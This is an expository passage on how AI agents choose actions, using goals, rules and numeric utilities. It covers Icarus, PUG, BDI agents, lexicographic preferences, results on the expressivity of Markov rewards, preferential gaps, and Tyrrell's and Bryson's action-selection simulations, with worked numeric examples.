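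On each cycle, the goal-driven Icarus agent infers what is true and then looks for a path down its hierarchy of skills. In city driving, Langley and colleagues describe paths that start from a goal such as being centred in a lane and end in an action such as steering by twice a measured angle. The agent can use a path only if no goal along it is already satisfied and the conditions of every newly started skill are met. If it finds no such path, it reaches an impasse and turns to means-ends analysis.

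Langley and Choi illustrate this with a robot hand and three blocks. Block A is on the table, B is on A, and C is on B. The goal is for A to be clear, meaning nothing is on top of it.

1. The agent has no stored skill for clearing a block, but unstacking B from A would have that effect. Before it can do this, B must be on A, B must be clear and the hand must be empty.
2. No skill produces this combined condition, so the agent splits it into its parts. Only "B is clear" is false, and it becomes the next subgoal.
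3. Unstacking C from B would clear B, and the agent can do it at once. But the hand now holds C, so "the hand is empty" has become false and is the next subgoal.
4. The agent puts C on the table. It can now unstack B from A, which leaves A clear, and it stops.

Just before the agent puts C down, it could instead stack C back on top of B. That would also empty the hand, and the conditions for that skill are met too. The agent prefers the skill with the fewest unmet conditions and breaks ties at random, so it may undo its own work by putting C back on B, and then have to recover by further search. Langley and Choi leave such missteps out of their trace.

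The agent still ranks skills by a number here, but the number measures only how close each skill is to being ready. A skill with one unmet condition ranks above a skill with two, even if the single condition would take an hour to meet and the other two would take a second each.

The agent also acts before it has a complete plan, running a selected skill as soon as the skill's conditions hold. This saves memory, because the agent keeps only its current stack of goals, but it can leave the agent in a situation it can't recover from. Icarus then restarts the problem and avoids the skill that caused the trouble. Restarting works well with blocks on a table, but it isn't possible for a car that has moved into the path of a lorry.

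Whenever the agent achieves a subgoal by problem solving, it stores the solution as a new skill. The trace above produces four. One of them clears a block by first clearing the block on top of it, so it calls itself indirectly and also works on taller towers. The agent can learn this skill from a single solved problem, whereas SHARSHA needs many trials to estimate one value. Langley and Choi also argue that a learned skill will achieve its goal if the agent can complete it, provided that the descriptions of its effects are accurate and nothing interferes. Their argument doesn't address how many moves the skill takes, so it applies equally to a skill that clears A in four moves and one that takes forty.

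When several paths are available, the agent chooses the one that has most in common, from the top down, with the path it followed on the previous cycle. This keeps it working on what it has started, so goal-driven Icarus avoids the delivery van's problem of repeatedly turning round. A second preference keeps the agent reactive by making it always work on the first part of a skill that doesn't hold. If someone puts C back on B, it notices and removes C again.

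### Why Icarus stopped using expected reward

ICARUS's developers have said little about why they made the change. In *ICARUS' Implications for the Standard Model of Mind*, Choi notes that the earliest version had reinforcement learning and that the main architecture no longer does, but gives no reason. Langley and Choi come closest to explaining it when they say they wanted to learn the structure and organisation of skills, and call the tuning of parameters "a secondary learning issue". This remark reflects their priorities and is not evidence that choosing by value had worked badly.

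There is probably also a technical reason. Means-ends analysis works backwards from a goal, so it requires a description of what each skill achieves, which a utility estimate of 11.8 for moving left doesn't provide. The estimate also depends on one reward function and one policy, whereas "unstacking C leaves B clear" is just as useful when the agent's goal changes.

### A goal as a utility of 1 or 0

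An ordinary goal is equivalent to a coarse utility that is 1 if the goal holds and 0 if it doesn't. When the outcome is uncertain, a plan's expected utility is the probability that the plan achieves the goal.

Suppose a van has to deliver ten packages by five o'clock. In the table below, the graded utility is one point for each package delivered minus 0.05 for each mile driven. All the numbers are invented.

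| Plan | Outcome | Miles | Expected utility of the goal | Expected graded utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 70% chance of ten packages, otherwise two | 40 | 0.70 | 7.6 − 2 = 5.6 |
| Motorway with a long diversion | 71% chance of ten packages, otherwise two | 200 | **0.71** | 7.68 − 10 = −2.32 |
| Side streets | Nine packages for certain | 30 | 0 | 9 − 1.5 = **7.5** |
| Stay at the depot | No packages | 0 | 0 | 0 |

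Under the goal, the long diversion comes first, because it adds one percentage point to the chance of complete success and the extra 160 miles don't count. Delivering nine packages counts as no better than staying at the depot. The graded utility reverses both judgements. Many goal-based planners would use even less information. The Icarus problem solver, for example, doesn't use probabilities, so it would treat both motorway plans simply as plans that achieve the goal.

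Conflicts between goals cause a different problem. If the van must also be back at the depot by five, and no plan achieves both goals, then a plan that achieves either one scores one out of two. To choose a plan, the agent needs to know which goal matters more, and by how much, and a list of goals doesn't contain that information.

### Preferred, other things equal

*Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) offers a more careful reading, in which having a goal means preferring that it holds, other things being equal. This gives goals a meaning in decision theory without assigning them numbers. It also limits what an agent may conclude from them. The van's goal justifies choosing ten packages over nine at the same mileage, but not driving another 160 miles for the tenth.

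Wellman and Doyle found that only some of the usual ways of reasoning with goals remain valid on this reading. An important case is the assumption that an agent with two goals should try to achieve both. Suppose the freeway car is in the middle lane at 66 miles per hour. An accident has slowed traffic just ahead to 30, while the left lane is moving at 70. The designer has given the car two goals, "travelling at 30" and "in the left lane", because achieving either would prevent a collision.

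| | At 66 mph | At 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| **Middle lane** | −10 | 5 |
| **Left lane** | 8 | −20 |

With these invented utilities, achieving either goal alone is a large improvement on −10. Achieving both is the worst outcome in the table, because the car would be moving at 30 in front of traffic moving at 70. An agent that simply worked through its list of goals would reach this worst outcome.

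On the strict reading, travelling at 30 isn't a goal in Wellman and Doyle's sense, because the car doesn't prefer it other things being equal. In the middle lane, travelling at 30 is better than travelling at 66, but in the left lane it is worse. The designer should have written the goal as "travelling at 30 if still in the middle lane". If two independent goals both pass the strict test, this problem can't arise. Achieving both is better than achieving only one, because the other is also a goal, and achieving only one is better than achieving neither.

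Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, go further and build numeric utilities out of goals. Each goal has one part that describes what should be true and another that describes when, such as a deadline or a period for which something must stay true. An agent can partly satisfy either one. One simple way to score the van is to multiply the fraction of packages delivered by a credit for timeliness at each moment, and take the highest result. If the van has delivered eight of its ten packages by five o'clock, when it gets full credit, and all ten by six, when it gets half credit, the results are 0.8 and 0.5, so its score is 0.8.

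The total utility then adds up the goals, each with its own weight, and includes a further term for the resources that the plan uses:

U = k₁G₁ + k₂G₂ + … + kᵣR

Here each G is the degree to which the plan satisfies one goal, R is the utility of the remaining resources, and the k's are weights. An agent can sometimes compare plans without calculating the whole sum. Suppose there is one goal, worth 1, and differences in resources can never be worth more than 0.2. A plan with a 90% chance of success then beats a plan with a 60% chance regardless of the resources each uses, because the difference of 0.3 is greater than 0.2. If the chances are 90% and 80%, the agent has to work out the resources each plan would use.

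Keeping the goals explicit also lets the agent use them to generate plans, which is hard to do from a utility function alone. But adding up the goals' utilities assumes that each goal contributes the same amount whether or not the others are met. In the freeway example, slowing to 30 adds 15 to the starting utility of −10, and changing lanes adds 18, so the sum for doing both would be 23, but the true utility is −20. The designer would have to add a term of −43 that applies only when both goals hold.

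### Goals with priorities

Early goal-driven Icarus agents worked on a fixed list of top-level goals. Choi's *Nomination and Prioritization of Goals in a Cognitive Architecture* replaced the list with goals that are added and dropped as the situation changes, each with a numeric priority. Every general goal has a default priority and a condition for when it is relevant. In Choi's city-driving program, being stopped and clear of a pedestrian has priority 10 and applies when there is a pedestrian ahead. Being clear of a vehicle has priority 5, and cruising in a lane, which always applies, has priority 1.

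Previously, a programmer would have given the agent a goal of being clear of all pedestrians, and the agent would have had that goal even on an empty road. Its skills could also deal with only one pedestrian at a time. In the new version, each pedestrian ahead produces a separate goal, which disappears when the pedestrian moves away. The agent acts on the most important goal first, then on the others if it can. In one run, it steered around a car blocking its lane while pressing the accelerator to get back to cruising speed.

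Icarus adjusts each goal's priority by multiplying its default priority by the degree to which the goal's condition matches the situation, a number from 0 to 1. Choi demonstrates this with an ambulance. Its goal of obeying traffic signals has a default priority of 2 and applies when there is a signal ahead and no emergency. The match for "no emergency" depends on an emergency level from 0 to 10, and a level of 8 gives a match of 0.2.

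| Goal | Emergency level 3 | Level 5 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a pedestrian directly ahead | 10 × 1 = **10** | **10** | **10** |
| Obey the signal | 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Cruise | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In Choi's run, the ambulance was waiting at a red light when its emergency level rose to 8. The priority of obeying the signal fell to 0.4, below that of cruising, and the ambulance drove through the red light. By the next junction the level was back to 3, and it obeyed the signal again. The two goals tie at level 5. This threshold follows from the initial priorities, 2 for obeying the signal and 1 for cruising, and was not itself written into the program. Changing the 2 to a 4 would move it to 7.5. With a pedestrian directly ahead, the ambulance would still stop at any emergency level.

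The same multiplication can have worse results. Suppose a pedestrian stepping off the kerb matches "pedestrian ahead" only to degree 0.4, while a parked van matches "vehicle ahead" completely. The pedestrian's goal scores 10 × 0.4 = 4 and the van's scores 5, so the car attends to the van first. ACT-R's PG also multiplies the value of a goal, but by a probability, whereas a degree of match measures how well a situation fits a definition. A pedestrian who only partly fits the definition of "ahead" may be in just as much danger as one who fits it fully.

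Choi tested the design by running two scenarios and describing what the agent did, and argues that quantitative measures would not be very representative for such a high-level capability. The runs show that the mechanism works and that its program is short, but not how often the priorities would lead to good driving.

The programmer supplied Choi's priorities. *Evaluative Cognition* points out that AI research generally assumes an agent can attach values to states of affairs, and asks where those values come from. It also treats selecting goals as one of the two main uses of such values. Choi's priorities have this role, since they determine which goal the agent pursues but don't affect which skill it uses to achieve that goal.

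### PUG and its motives

PUG (Planning with Utilities and Goals) is a successor to Icarus that uses numbers for both purposes. Langley's *Integrating Plan Generation, Execution, and Monitoring for Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* describes it as attaching utilities to symbolic goals and evaluating plans by mental simulation, predicting step by step what would happen if the agent carried them out.

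The utilities come from structures called motives. Each motive specifies a relation, such as the robot being at an object, and a formula for that relation's utility in the current situation. *A Unified Formalism for Constructing Embodied Agents* (Langley, Katz and Sridharan, 2023) distinguishes two types. An achievement motive gives its utility once, when the relation first holds. A maintenance motive gives its utility on every cycle while its conditions hold, and this utility is often negative, to represent things the agent should avoid. If several motives concern the same relation, PUG adds their utilities.

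A goal in PUG is a relation that has high utility but doesn't yet hold. Relations can also hold to a degree. *Motion Planning and Continuous Control in a Unified Cognitive Architecture* (Langley and Katz, 2022) describes a version called PUG/C, in which the robot's speed towards an object is 0.3 times the amount by which the relation "at the object" falls short of a full match. If the match is 0.518, the shortfall is 0.482 and the robot moves 0.145 units per cycle. The robot slows down as it gets closer because the shortfall shrinks.

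Langley and Katz describe two motives for a simulated robot that must reach a target without hitting obstacles. Reaching the target is an achievement motive worth 10, and touching an obstacle is a maintenance motive worth −20 per cycle. The table applies these values to four invented paths, all of which reach the target.

| Path | Cycles | Cycles in contact | Total utility | Average per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
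| Straight through an obstacle | 60 | 4 | 10 − 80 = −70 | −1.17 |
| Around it | 100 | 0 | **10** | **0.10** |
| Around it by a longer way | 125 | 0 | **10** | 0.08 |
| Straight through, slowly | 120 | 5 | 10 − 100 = −90 | −0.75 |

A planner that checked only whether the robot reached the target would rank all these paths equally. Under PUG's motives, going around scores far higher than going straight through. The type of motive also matters. If reaching the target were a maintenance motive, the first robot could wait beside the target and collect 10 on every cycle, and after nine cycles it would more than make up for the collision.

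How PUG combines utilities over time also affects the ranking. It adds them to a running total on each simulated cycle, but Langley and Katz report and compare averages. Both clean paths have a total of 10, so only the average ranks the shorter one higher, although neither motive refers to time. Among paths with negative totals, however, averaging favours longer ones because it spreads the harm over more cycles. In the table, the slow collision involves more contact than the fast one and has a lower total but a higher average. This matters only when the robot can't find a clean path, because comparing averages could then lead it to choose the more harmful of two bad ones.

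### How goals and numbers share the search

In Langley and Katz's main example, three obstacles stand between the robot and its target. PUG begins with the skills that serve its goals, moving towards the target and turning to face it. It simulates them and finds that the robot would run through the first obstacle, for an average utility of −1.137. The negative utility comes from contact with that obstacle, so PUG looks for skills that would prevent the contact and finds two, avoiding the obstacle on the left and avoiding it on the right.

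PUG simulates both. Each gets the robot past the first obstacle but into another, and each scores −0.652, so PUG picks one at random. It then repeats the process for the second obstacle. The two resulting paths score 0.097 and 0.090, and PUG takes the higher-scoring one. If the 10 points for reaching the target are the only utility on these paths, they last about 103 and 111 cycles, so the path with the higher average utility is the slightly faster one.

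The symbols keep the search small. A planner that tried every combination of left and right would have to simulate 2ᴺ plans for N obstacles, or 1,024 for ten. If each repair removes one collision without causing new ones, PUG needs one simulation at the start and two per obstacle, or 21 for ten. PUG uses the numbers to choose between skills that would both work, a choice the goal-driven Icarus agent left to chance. But PUG follows only the best option at each stage, so it can miss a better plan that starts with a different option. Langley and Katz acknowledge that it can get stuck in a dead end.

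Because both the goal and its side effects have a utility, the agent can also decide that a goal isn't worth achieving, whereas a means-ends planner gives up a goal only when it fails to find a way to achieve it. If every path to the target touches an obstacle for even one cycle, the best total is 10 − 20 = −10, and the robot would do better to stay where it is. Langley and Katz gave an earlier version of PUG ten missions in which a robot had to deliver sensors to sites near dangerous areas, and they report that in some cases it abandoned goals because the side effects would have offset the benefits.

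The published motives leave out much of what a graded utility could express. The robot scores the full 10 if it gets within a quarter of a unit of the target and nothing if it stops just outside that range. It also loses nothing for passing very close to an obstacle. These limits come from the example rather than the architecture. PUG's language allows formulas that rise smoothly with distance, but a programmer has to write them.

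### Commitment to a plan

An agent that can compare its plans numerically could do so on every cycle, but this would take a lot of computation. PUG's search with three obstacles took five simulations. If each simulated path was about 100 cycles long, one decision took about 500 simulated cycles, and repeating the search on every cycle of the journey would take tens of thousands. The agent could also dither like the delivery van. PUG instead watches for anomalies while it carries out a plan and makes a new plan when it detects one.

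This kind of commitment is central to belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Their beliefs describe the world, their desires are states they want to bring about, and their intentions are plans they have decided to carry out. The design draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that people with limited time to think need intentions to settle questions they would otherwise keep reopening. A BDI agent typically keeps an intention until it has succeeded, become impossible or lost its purpose, even if a slightly better option appears.

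*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) suggests that human thinking is similarly divided into a phase for selecting a goal and a phase for pursuing it, and that people evaluate things differently in each. If that is right, an option that would have won during selection may have little influence once pursuit has begun.

An agent that commits to a skill may pass up a real improvement. Goal-driven Icarus continues with a skill until it achieves the goal or can no longer run the skill, however attractive the alternatives have become. *A Value-Driven Architecture for Intelligent Behavior* describes the opposite approach, in which the agent abandons a skill when its expected reward falls too low. A designer can combine the two by setting a margin. Suppose the van changes its delivery only when another is better by at least 0.5. If its current delivery is worth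 6.0 and the other 5.9, the van keeps going even when traffic moves each value up or down by 0.2. If a closed road cuts the current delivery's value to 2.0, the van turns round.

Before a BDI agent can commit to a plan, it also has to choose one, usually from a library in which several plans may achieve the same goal. A simple agent takes the first that applies. In *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017), the agent instead chooses according to its user's preferences and values. "Values" here means things a person cares about, such as health, not expected sums of reward.

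Suppose the goal is for the user to have dinner, and the agent can either order a pizza or cook vegetables. Both options achieve the goal, so the goal alone can't determine which one to choose. Pizza scores −1 for health and 3 for enjoyment, and vegetables score 2 and 0. If health has a weight of 3 and enjoyment a weight of 2, pizza gets −3 + 6 = 3 and vegetables get 6, so the agent cooks. If the weight on health is only 1.5, pizza gets 4.5 and vegetables get 3, so the agent orders the pizza.

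## Goals, rules and numbers compared directly

Most of the systems described so far mix goals, rules and numbers, so it is hard to credit a success to any one method. More direct comparisons come from proofs about what each method can express, simulations that run several selection mechanisms in the same world, and a study in which people wrote both goals and rewards for the same tasks.

### When one number can reproduce a strict order

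A strict list of priorities ranks options as a dictionary ranks words. The first letter decides, and the second letter matters only if the first is the same. This is a lexicographic order. Suppose a car ranks manoeuvres by safety and uses speed only to break exact ties. If safety comes in whole-number levels and speed runs from 0 to 9, the formula

U = 10 × safety + speed

produces the same ranking. A manoeuvre with safety 7 and speed 0 scores 70, while one with safety 6 and speed 9 scores 69. A level of safety is worth 10, and speed can never make up more than 9.

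The match holds only when outcomes are certain. Suppose one manoeuvre has safety 7 for certain and speed 0, and another has an even chance of safety 7 or 6 and speed 9. Their expected utilities are 70 and 65 + 9 = 74, so the car takes the riskier one. To gain nine points of speed, it would accept any chance below 90% of losing a level of safety. Raising the weight on safety from 10 to 1,000 lowers that threshold to 0.9%, but no finite weight lowers it to zero.

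If safety and speed are both continuous, no formula works even when outcomes are certain. The economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued utility can reproduce a lexicographic order over continuous quantities. The proof supposes that such a utility exists and derives a contradiction:

1. At each level of safety, the fastest manoeuvre must score higher than the slowest, so their two scores mark out an interval on the number line.
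2. The intervals for different levels can't overlap, because the slowest manoeuvre at a higher level of safety still beats the fastest at a lower one.
3. Every interval contains at least one fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as levels of safety.
4. Fractions can go in a numbered list (first, second, third and so on), but the points on a continuous scale can't. There are too many levels of safety for the fractions to go round.

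This is less of a problem in practice, because computers round their numbers. If the car measures safety to the nearest thousandth, any weight above 9,000 reproduces the strict order for certain outcomes, and finer measurement requires a larger weight.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, trace the difficulty to continuity, a standard assumption of expected utility theory. Suppose a passenger would rather arrive ten minutes early than on time, and would rather arrive on time than die in a crash. Continuity requires that, for some probability of a crash, the passenger finds arriving early with that risk as good as arriving on time without it. Under their "Safety First" axiom, no such probability exists, because any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes an option worse than every safe one.

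An agent can follow that axiom and still use numbers, but it needs two. Building on Hausner's 1954 theorem, Shakerinava and colleagues show that the agent can keep a probability of staying safe and an expected reward, and compare the rewards only if the probabilities are equal. In their four-step example, the agent gives up a high reward on the right because the left is safer. From another state, where both directions are equally safe, it goes right and collects more reward.

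### Whether strict priority is worth having

Suppose one route carries a collision risk of 1.0 in a million and another carries 1.1 in a million but is an hour shorter. A car that ranks its goals lexicographically, with safety first, takes the longer route, and would do so even if the difference were a week. A car with a single utility has to weigh the collision risk against travel time. If a collision is as bad as losing 10,000 hours, the extra safety is worth 3.6 seconds, so an hour's detour is far too long. The detour makes sense only if a collision is at least as bad as losing ten million hours, or more than 1,100 years.

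Under strict priority, speed also hardly ever affects the choice when the car estimates risk on a fine scale, because exact ties in risk hardly ever occur. Strict priority would also keep the car in the garage, as would a shield that allows no risk.

A natural remedy is to allow some slack, as in a method by Wray and colleagues (2015) that Shakerinava and colleagues mention. The car ignores small differences in risk and then picks the fastest remaining route. But slack can make choices inconsistent. In this invented example, the slack is 1 in a million:

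| Route | Risk per million trips | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3 |
| B | 1.8 | 2 |
| C | 2.6 | 1 |

When the car compares the routes in pairs, it prefers B to A and C to B, because each difference in risk is within the slack. But it prefers A to C, because their risks differ by 1.6, which exceeds the slack, so no route is best. The designer can remove this cycle by measuring slack from the safest available route. Only A and B then remain, and the car selects B. But if roadworks close A, the car switches from B to C, even though it had not chosen A.

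Strict order works better when the higher criteria are coarse. The freeway program checks only whether a collision is imminent, and on most cycles none is, so the lower entries still have plenty of influence. Soar's symbolic preferences likewise often leave several skills, which Soar then ranks numerically.

### Turning goals into rewards

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) proves two propositions about whether rewards can express everything goals can. It assumes that the effects of actions are certain and that an agent with a goal reaches it in the fewest possible steps.

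Their first proposition is that rewards can sometimes produce a behaviour that no goal can. Suppose the designer wants a car to reach the station by a scenic road, although there is a shortcut. A reward function can make the scenic road the best plan, but no description of the final state can, because the shortcut reaches the same state in fewer steps.

The reward function in the paper's proof gives zero for everything, so every policy is optimal, including taking the scenic road, taking the shortcut and driving in circles. The proof is valid, but the reward does not favour the scenic road over the alternatives. By the paper's definition, this reward is underspecified, meaning that it also allows other behaviour.

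A more useful result holds if the reward can depend on the whole state. The designer gives 0 for each action along the scenic road, including stopping at the end, and −1 for any other action. The scenic road then has a total of 0, and every alternative has a negative total. This works as long as the route never passes through the same state twice, which the proposition also requires. But the designer has then specified the right action at every step, which amounts to writing rules as numbers. It would be simpler to add the fact "has passed the lake" to the state and make it part of the goal.

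Their second proposition is that any correct goal can be converted into a correct reward. The agent receives a positive reward for ending the task when the goal's facts are true, and nothing otherwise. Discounting the reward encourages the agent to finish quickly. With a reward of 10 and a discount rate of 0.9, the discounted reward is 6.6 after four steps and 5.3 after six. This is the coarse utility of 1 or 0 from the previous section, with a discount for time added.

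The printed formula has a flaw when a goal contains several facts. It rewards each fact separately and adds up the results, so even this simple, seemingly obvious conversion can produce an agent that achieves one of two facts and stops with half the reward. With a discount rate of 0.9, stopping early gives more reward if the second fact would take seven or more further steps, because 0.9⁷ is less than a half. At 0.99, the threshold is 69 steps. The designer can fix this by giving the reward only when all the facts hold together.

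### Tasks that no reward can express

Rewards usually depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some tasks, no such reward ranks behaviours as the designer wants.

One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. Suppose a car makes a daily round trip and should take the toll road on exactly one leg, either out or back. Its reward on each leg depends only on that leg and the road it takes. The table uses invented rewards, with any discount for the return leg already applied.

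| Policy | Acceptable? | Reward out | Reward back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toll road out, free road back | Yes | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Free road out, toll road back | Yes | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Toll road both ways | No | 5 | 4 | **9** |
| Free road both ways | No | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The acceptable totals add up to 14, and so do the unacceptable ones. The two sums are equal whatever the rewards are, because each pair of policies contains the same four rewards. If both acceptable policies are optimal, neither unacceptable policy can score higher, so both must score the same as the acceptable ones. No choice of rewards therefore puts both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones.

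This matters only to a designer who wants to leave both acceptable policies open. Rewarding the toll road out and the free road back would produce one good policy, which may be enough. The designer can also record whether the car has already used the toll road that day and reward the second leg accordingly. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, a shorter version of the work, suggests using such failures to detect that the agent's state description is incomplete. A rule or goal about using the toll road once would also need a record of whether the car had used it.

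Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They tried it on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that expressed them, so the problem isn't confined to contrived examples. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will run may therefore be unable to write the reward in advance.

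*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends the negative results to tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Markovian rewards can express almost none of these. One exception is a fixed weighted sum of objectives, like those of the four freeway drivers. As an example of risk, suppose a passenger prefers a trip that is certain to total 50 points over one with an even chance of 0 or 100. The expected totals are equal. Using the square root of the total would favour the certain 50, by an expected 7.1 to 5, but the value of an extra point would then depend on how many points the trip had already earned, which a reward for one step doesn't include.

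### Values that may not fit on one scale

All these results assume that the user has a definite ranking for the designer to reproduce. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people sometimes have none, because some of their values have no common scale. Its example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor consider them equally good.

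They call this a preferential gap. One way to distinguish it from a tie is to improve one option slightly. If the two countries were exactly tied, an extra £10 a year in one of them should be enough to decide between them, so if it isn't, they weren't tied. Real numbers can't represent a preferential gap, because given any two, either one is larger or they are equal.

The main reply is that a person with gaps in their preferences can end up worse off through a series of trades, none of which seems objectionable. Suppose someone can't rank a quiet flat against a central one, and a difference of £500 wouldn't settle the choice. The person swaps the quiet flat for the central one, then pays £500 to swap back, and ends up with the same flat and £500 less. Gustafsson (2022) uses such arguments, known as money pumps, to defend the claim that a rational agent must be able to rank every pair of options.

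Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find the reply unconvincing because the person has a simple defence, taken from 2023 work by Thornley and Petersen. The person refuses any option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Since they gave up the quiet flat without a fee, they won't accept it with one. The defence works in this example, but it requires the agent to remember the offers it has refused, and an agent that compares only its present options doesn't remember them.

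A more practical reply is that agents often work in settings where people do make trade-offs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people are usually willing to put their values on one scale within a particular context, even if they are unwilling to do so in general. Most passengers could weigh thirty seconds against a lane change. The objection is much stronger for an agent that advises people on where to live. Such an agent could keep separate scores for freedom and security and show the user the conflict, much as a tie in Soar exposes a missing preference.

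### A simulated animal with too many needs

A method's expressiveness matters only if someone can build a good agent with it. *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (Tyrrell, 1993) tested several methods on a simulated animal that has to find food and water, avoid predators and other hazards, keep clean, get home before dark and reproduce. The animal often misperceives anything that isn't next to it. Its score is the number of times it mates before it dies, so survival helps only by giving it more chances to mate.

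The tests used a standard world and three variants. One variant changed how well the animal could see, and another made its navigation less reliable. The third made its actions more likely to go wrong and changed how much energy they used and how visible they made the animal. Each mechanism had about 1,650 runs in each world.

Several years later, Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* tested a prioritised reactive plan in the same four worlds. The plan is an ordered list of conditions and responses, which makes it the closest method in the comparison to rule-based selection. The table combines both sets of results.

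| Mechanism | Standard | Vision | Navigation | Action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading activation: linked actions pass activation to one another | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Lorenz's model: pressure from an unmet need builds up over time | 2.39 | 1.40 | 2.48 | 4.58 | 2.71 |
| Hierarchical decisions: one option wins at each level | 6.69 | 3.48 | 6.48 | 7.79 | 6.11 |
| Drives: the most urgent need wins, and rules pick an action for it | 6.44 | 3.29 | 6.41 | 8.78 | 6.23 |
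| Extended Rosenblatt and Payton: every need scores the actions | 8.09 | 3.61 | 8.16 | **13.38** | 8.31 |
| Prioritised reactive plan | **9.12** | **4.02** | **9.67** | 11.23 | 8.51 |

### What the combined scores gained

Tyrrell attributes much of the success of the extended Rosenblatt and Payton network to compromise between needs. Suppose an animal is near a hazard and some food. Moving south scores 8 for avoiding the hazard and 0 for reaching the food, while moving west scores 6 and 7. If only the most urgent need counts, here avoiding the hazard, the animal goes south. If both needs count, west is better, by 13 to 8 when the scores are simply added. The drives mechanism can't find this compromise because it selects actions by the most urgent need alone.

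A basic version of the same network, which simply added up its inputs, always scored zero because it did not favour an action that meets a need, such as mating, over one that only leads towards meeting it, such as approaching a mate. The average rose to 8.31 after Tyrrell added penalties for delay and uncertainty and changed the rule for combining scores.

Even a single number can take careful thought to design. In the drives mechanism, Tyrrell calculated thirst as the animal's lack of water plus the product of that lack and the strength of the water it perceived. Only adding the two quantities would send an animal with no thirst to drink whenever it saw a pool, and only multiplying them would stop a dying animal from searching when no water was in sight.

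Lorenz's model scored less than half as much as the drives mechanism, although the models are otherwise similar. Its pressure depends on both how long the animal has been thirsty and how thirsty it is now, and the two diverged during the animal's life. Tyrrell argues that past thirst should affect a choice only through what the animal has learned from it. Reinforcement learning follows the same principle, since its values include only future rewards.

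Pattie Maes's spreading activation network is the closest of these mechanisms to goal-based selection. Each action has conditions and effects, and activation passes from an action that can't yet run to the actions that would make it possible. The network's very poor score is weak evidence against goal-based selection, because Tyrrell traces the failure mainly to how the network divides activation among its links, a problem that means-ends analysis doesn't have.

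Tyrrell describes comparisons between the scores as fairly weak evidence. None of the mechanisms learned, and Tyrrell set each one's numbers by hand through trial and error, spending about the same time on each. The difference between drives and hierarchical decisions is smaller than the likely sampling error, and the winning network was Tyrrell's own extension of an earlier design.

### Bryson's simpler plan

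Bryson started with a plan that only pursued mates. The animal lived for less than half a day on average but scored slightly over 2, far more than the spreading activation network. Bryson then added other responses in order of priority, from fleeing predators at the top to sleeping at home at the bottom. Two of these responses, heading home and looking around for predators, pause for at least five cycles after they run so that lower-priority responses can run.

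At that stage, the plan scored about 65% as high as Tyrrell's best network. Bryson watched the animal step by step and found several faults that were easy to correct. For example, cats often killed the animal while it froze to avoid detection, so Bryson added a condition that prevented freezing when a cat was near.

Extra conditions didn't solve other problems, which involved trade-offs. An animal that reacted to every possible predator had too little time to mate, and one that reacted to too few died early. Bryson therefore tried random settings for six numeric thresholds in 4,400 trials and retested the best. This search raised the average score by 25%. The final plan beat the network by 11% to 19% in three of the four worlds. Those margins are smaller than the gain from the search, so the rule-like plan might not have won in any world without numeric tuning.

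Across all four worlds combined, the plan's lead was not statistically significant. In the variant that changed the animal's actions, the network stayed well ahead even after Bryson had looked at the simulator's code and revised the plan. Bryson also acknowledges that having an earlier result to beat was an advantage.

The plan did especially well when Bryson made food much scarcer, scoring 8.17 in the standard world to the network's 4.77. It again led in every world except the one with altered actions. Oddly, in the navigation variant the plan scored higher with little food (10.79) than with plenty (9.67), possibly because the animal spent too much time eating when food was easy to find.

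The evidence that the plan was simpler to build is better. It contained 26 thresholds, and 20 of them took one of four standard values. The network had 264 weights, of which 189 were either 1 or −1 and the other 75 took 37 different values. Searching over the other six thresholds is manageable, but searching over 75 weights would be far harder. Bryson wrote the plan's code in about six days spread over three weeks.

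Bryson concludes that an agent can do well while ignoring much of the information available to it. The results support that, but they don't show that rules can replace numbers. The animal used a strict list to choose an activity, but numeric measurements still helped it carry the activity out. For example, it combined several perceptions to choose a direction when it chased a mate or ran from a predator.

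### What people can write and understand

Programmers chose the numbers for the simulated animals, but a household robot may need instructions from its owner. Rani and colleagues tested how well people without AI expertise can write and interpret goals and rewards. Their main study had 30 participants, most of whom had never taken an AI course. Fifteen wrote specifications, and the other fifteen predicted behaviour from specifications they were given.

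The tasks came from three domains: a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that picked up a passenger and had to keep its battery charged. Each domain had six or seven facts and four or five actions. Participants who wrote specifications watched a video of the desired behaviour. To write a goal, they selected the facts that should be true at the end. To write a reward, they filled in a grid with scores for taking particular actions while particular facts were true.

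| Test of writing | Participants | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that highlighted facts becoming false | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Suitcase robot only, with scores for facts alone | 15 | 67% | 67% |

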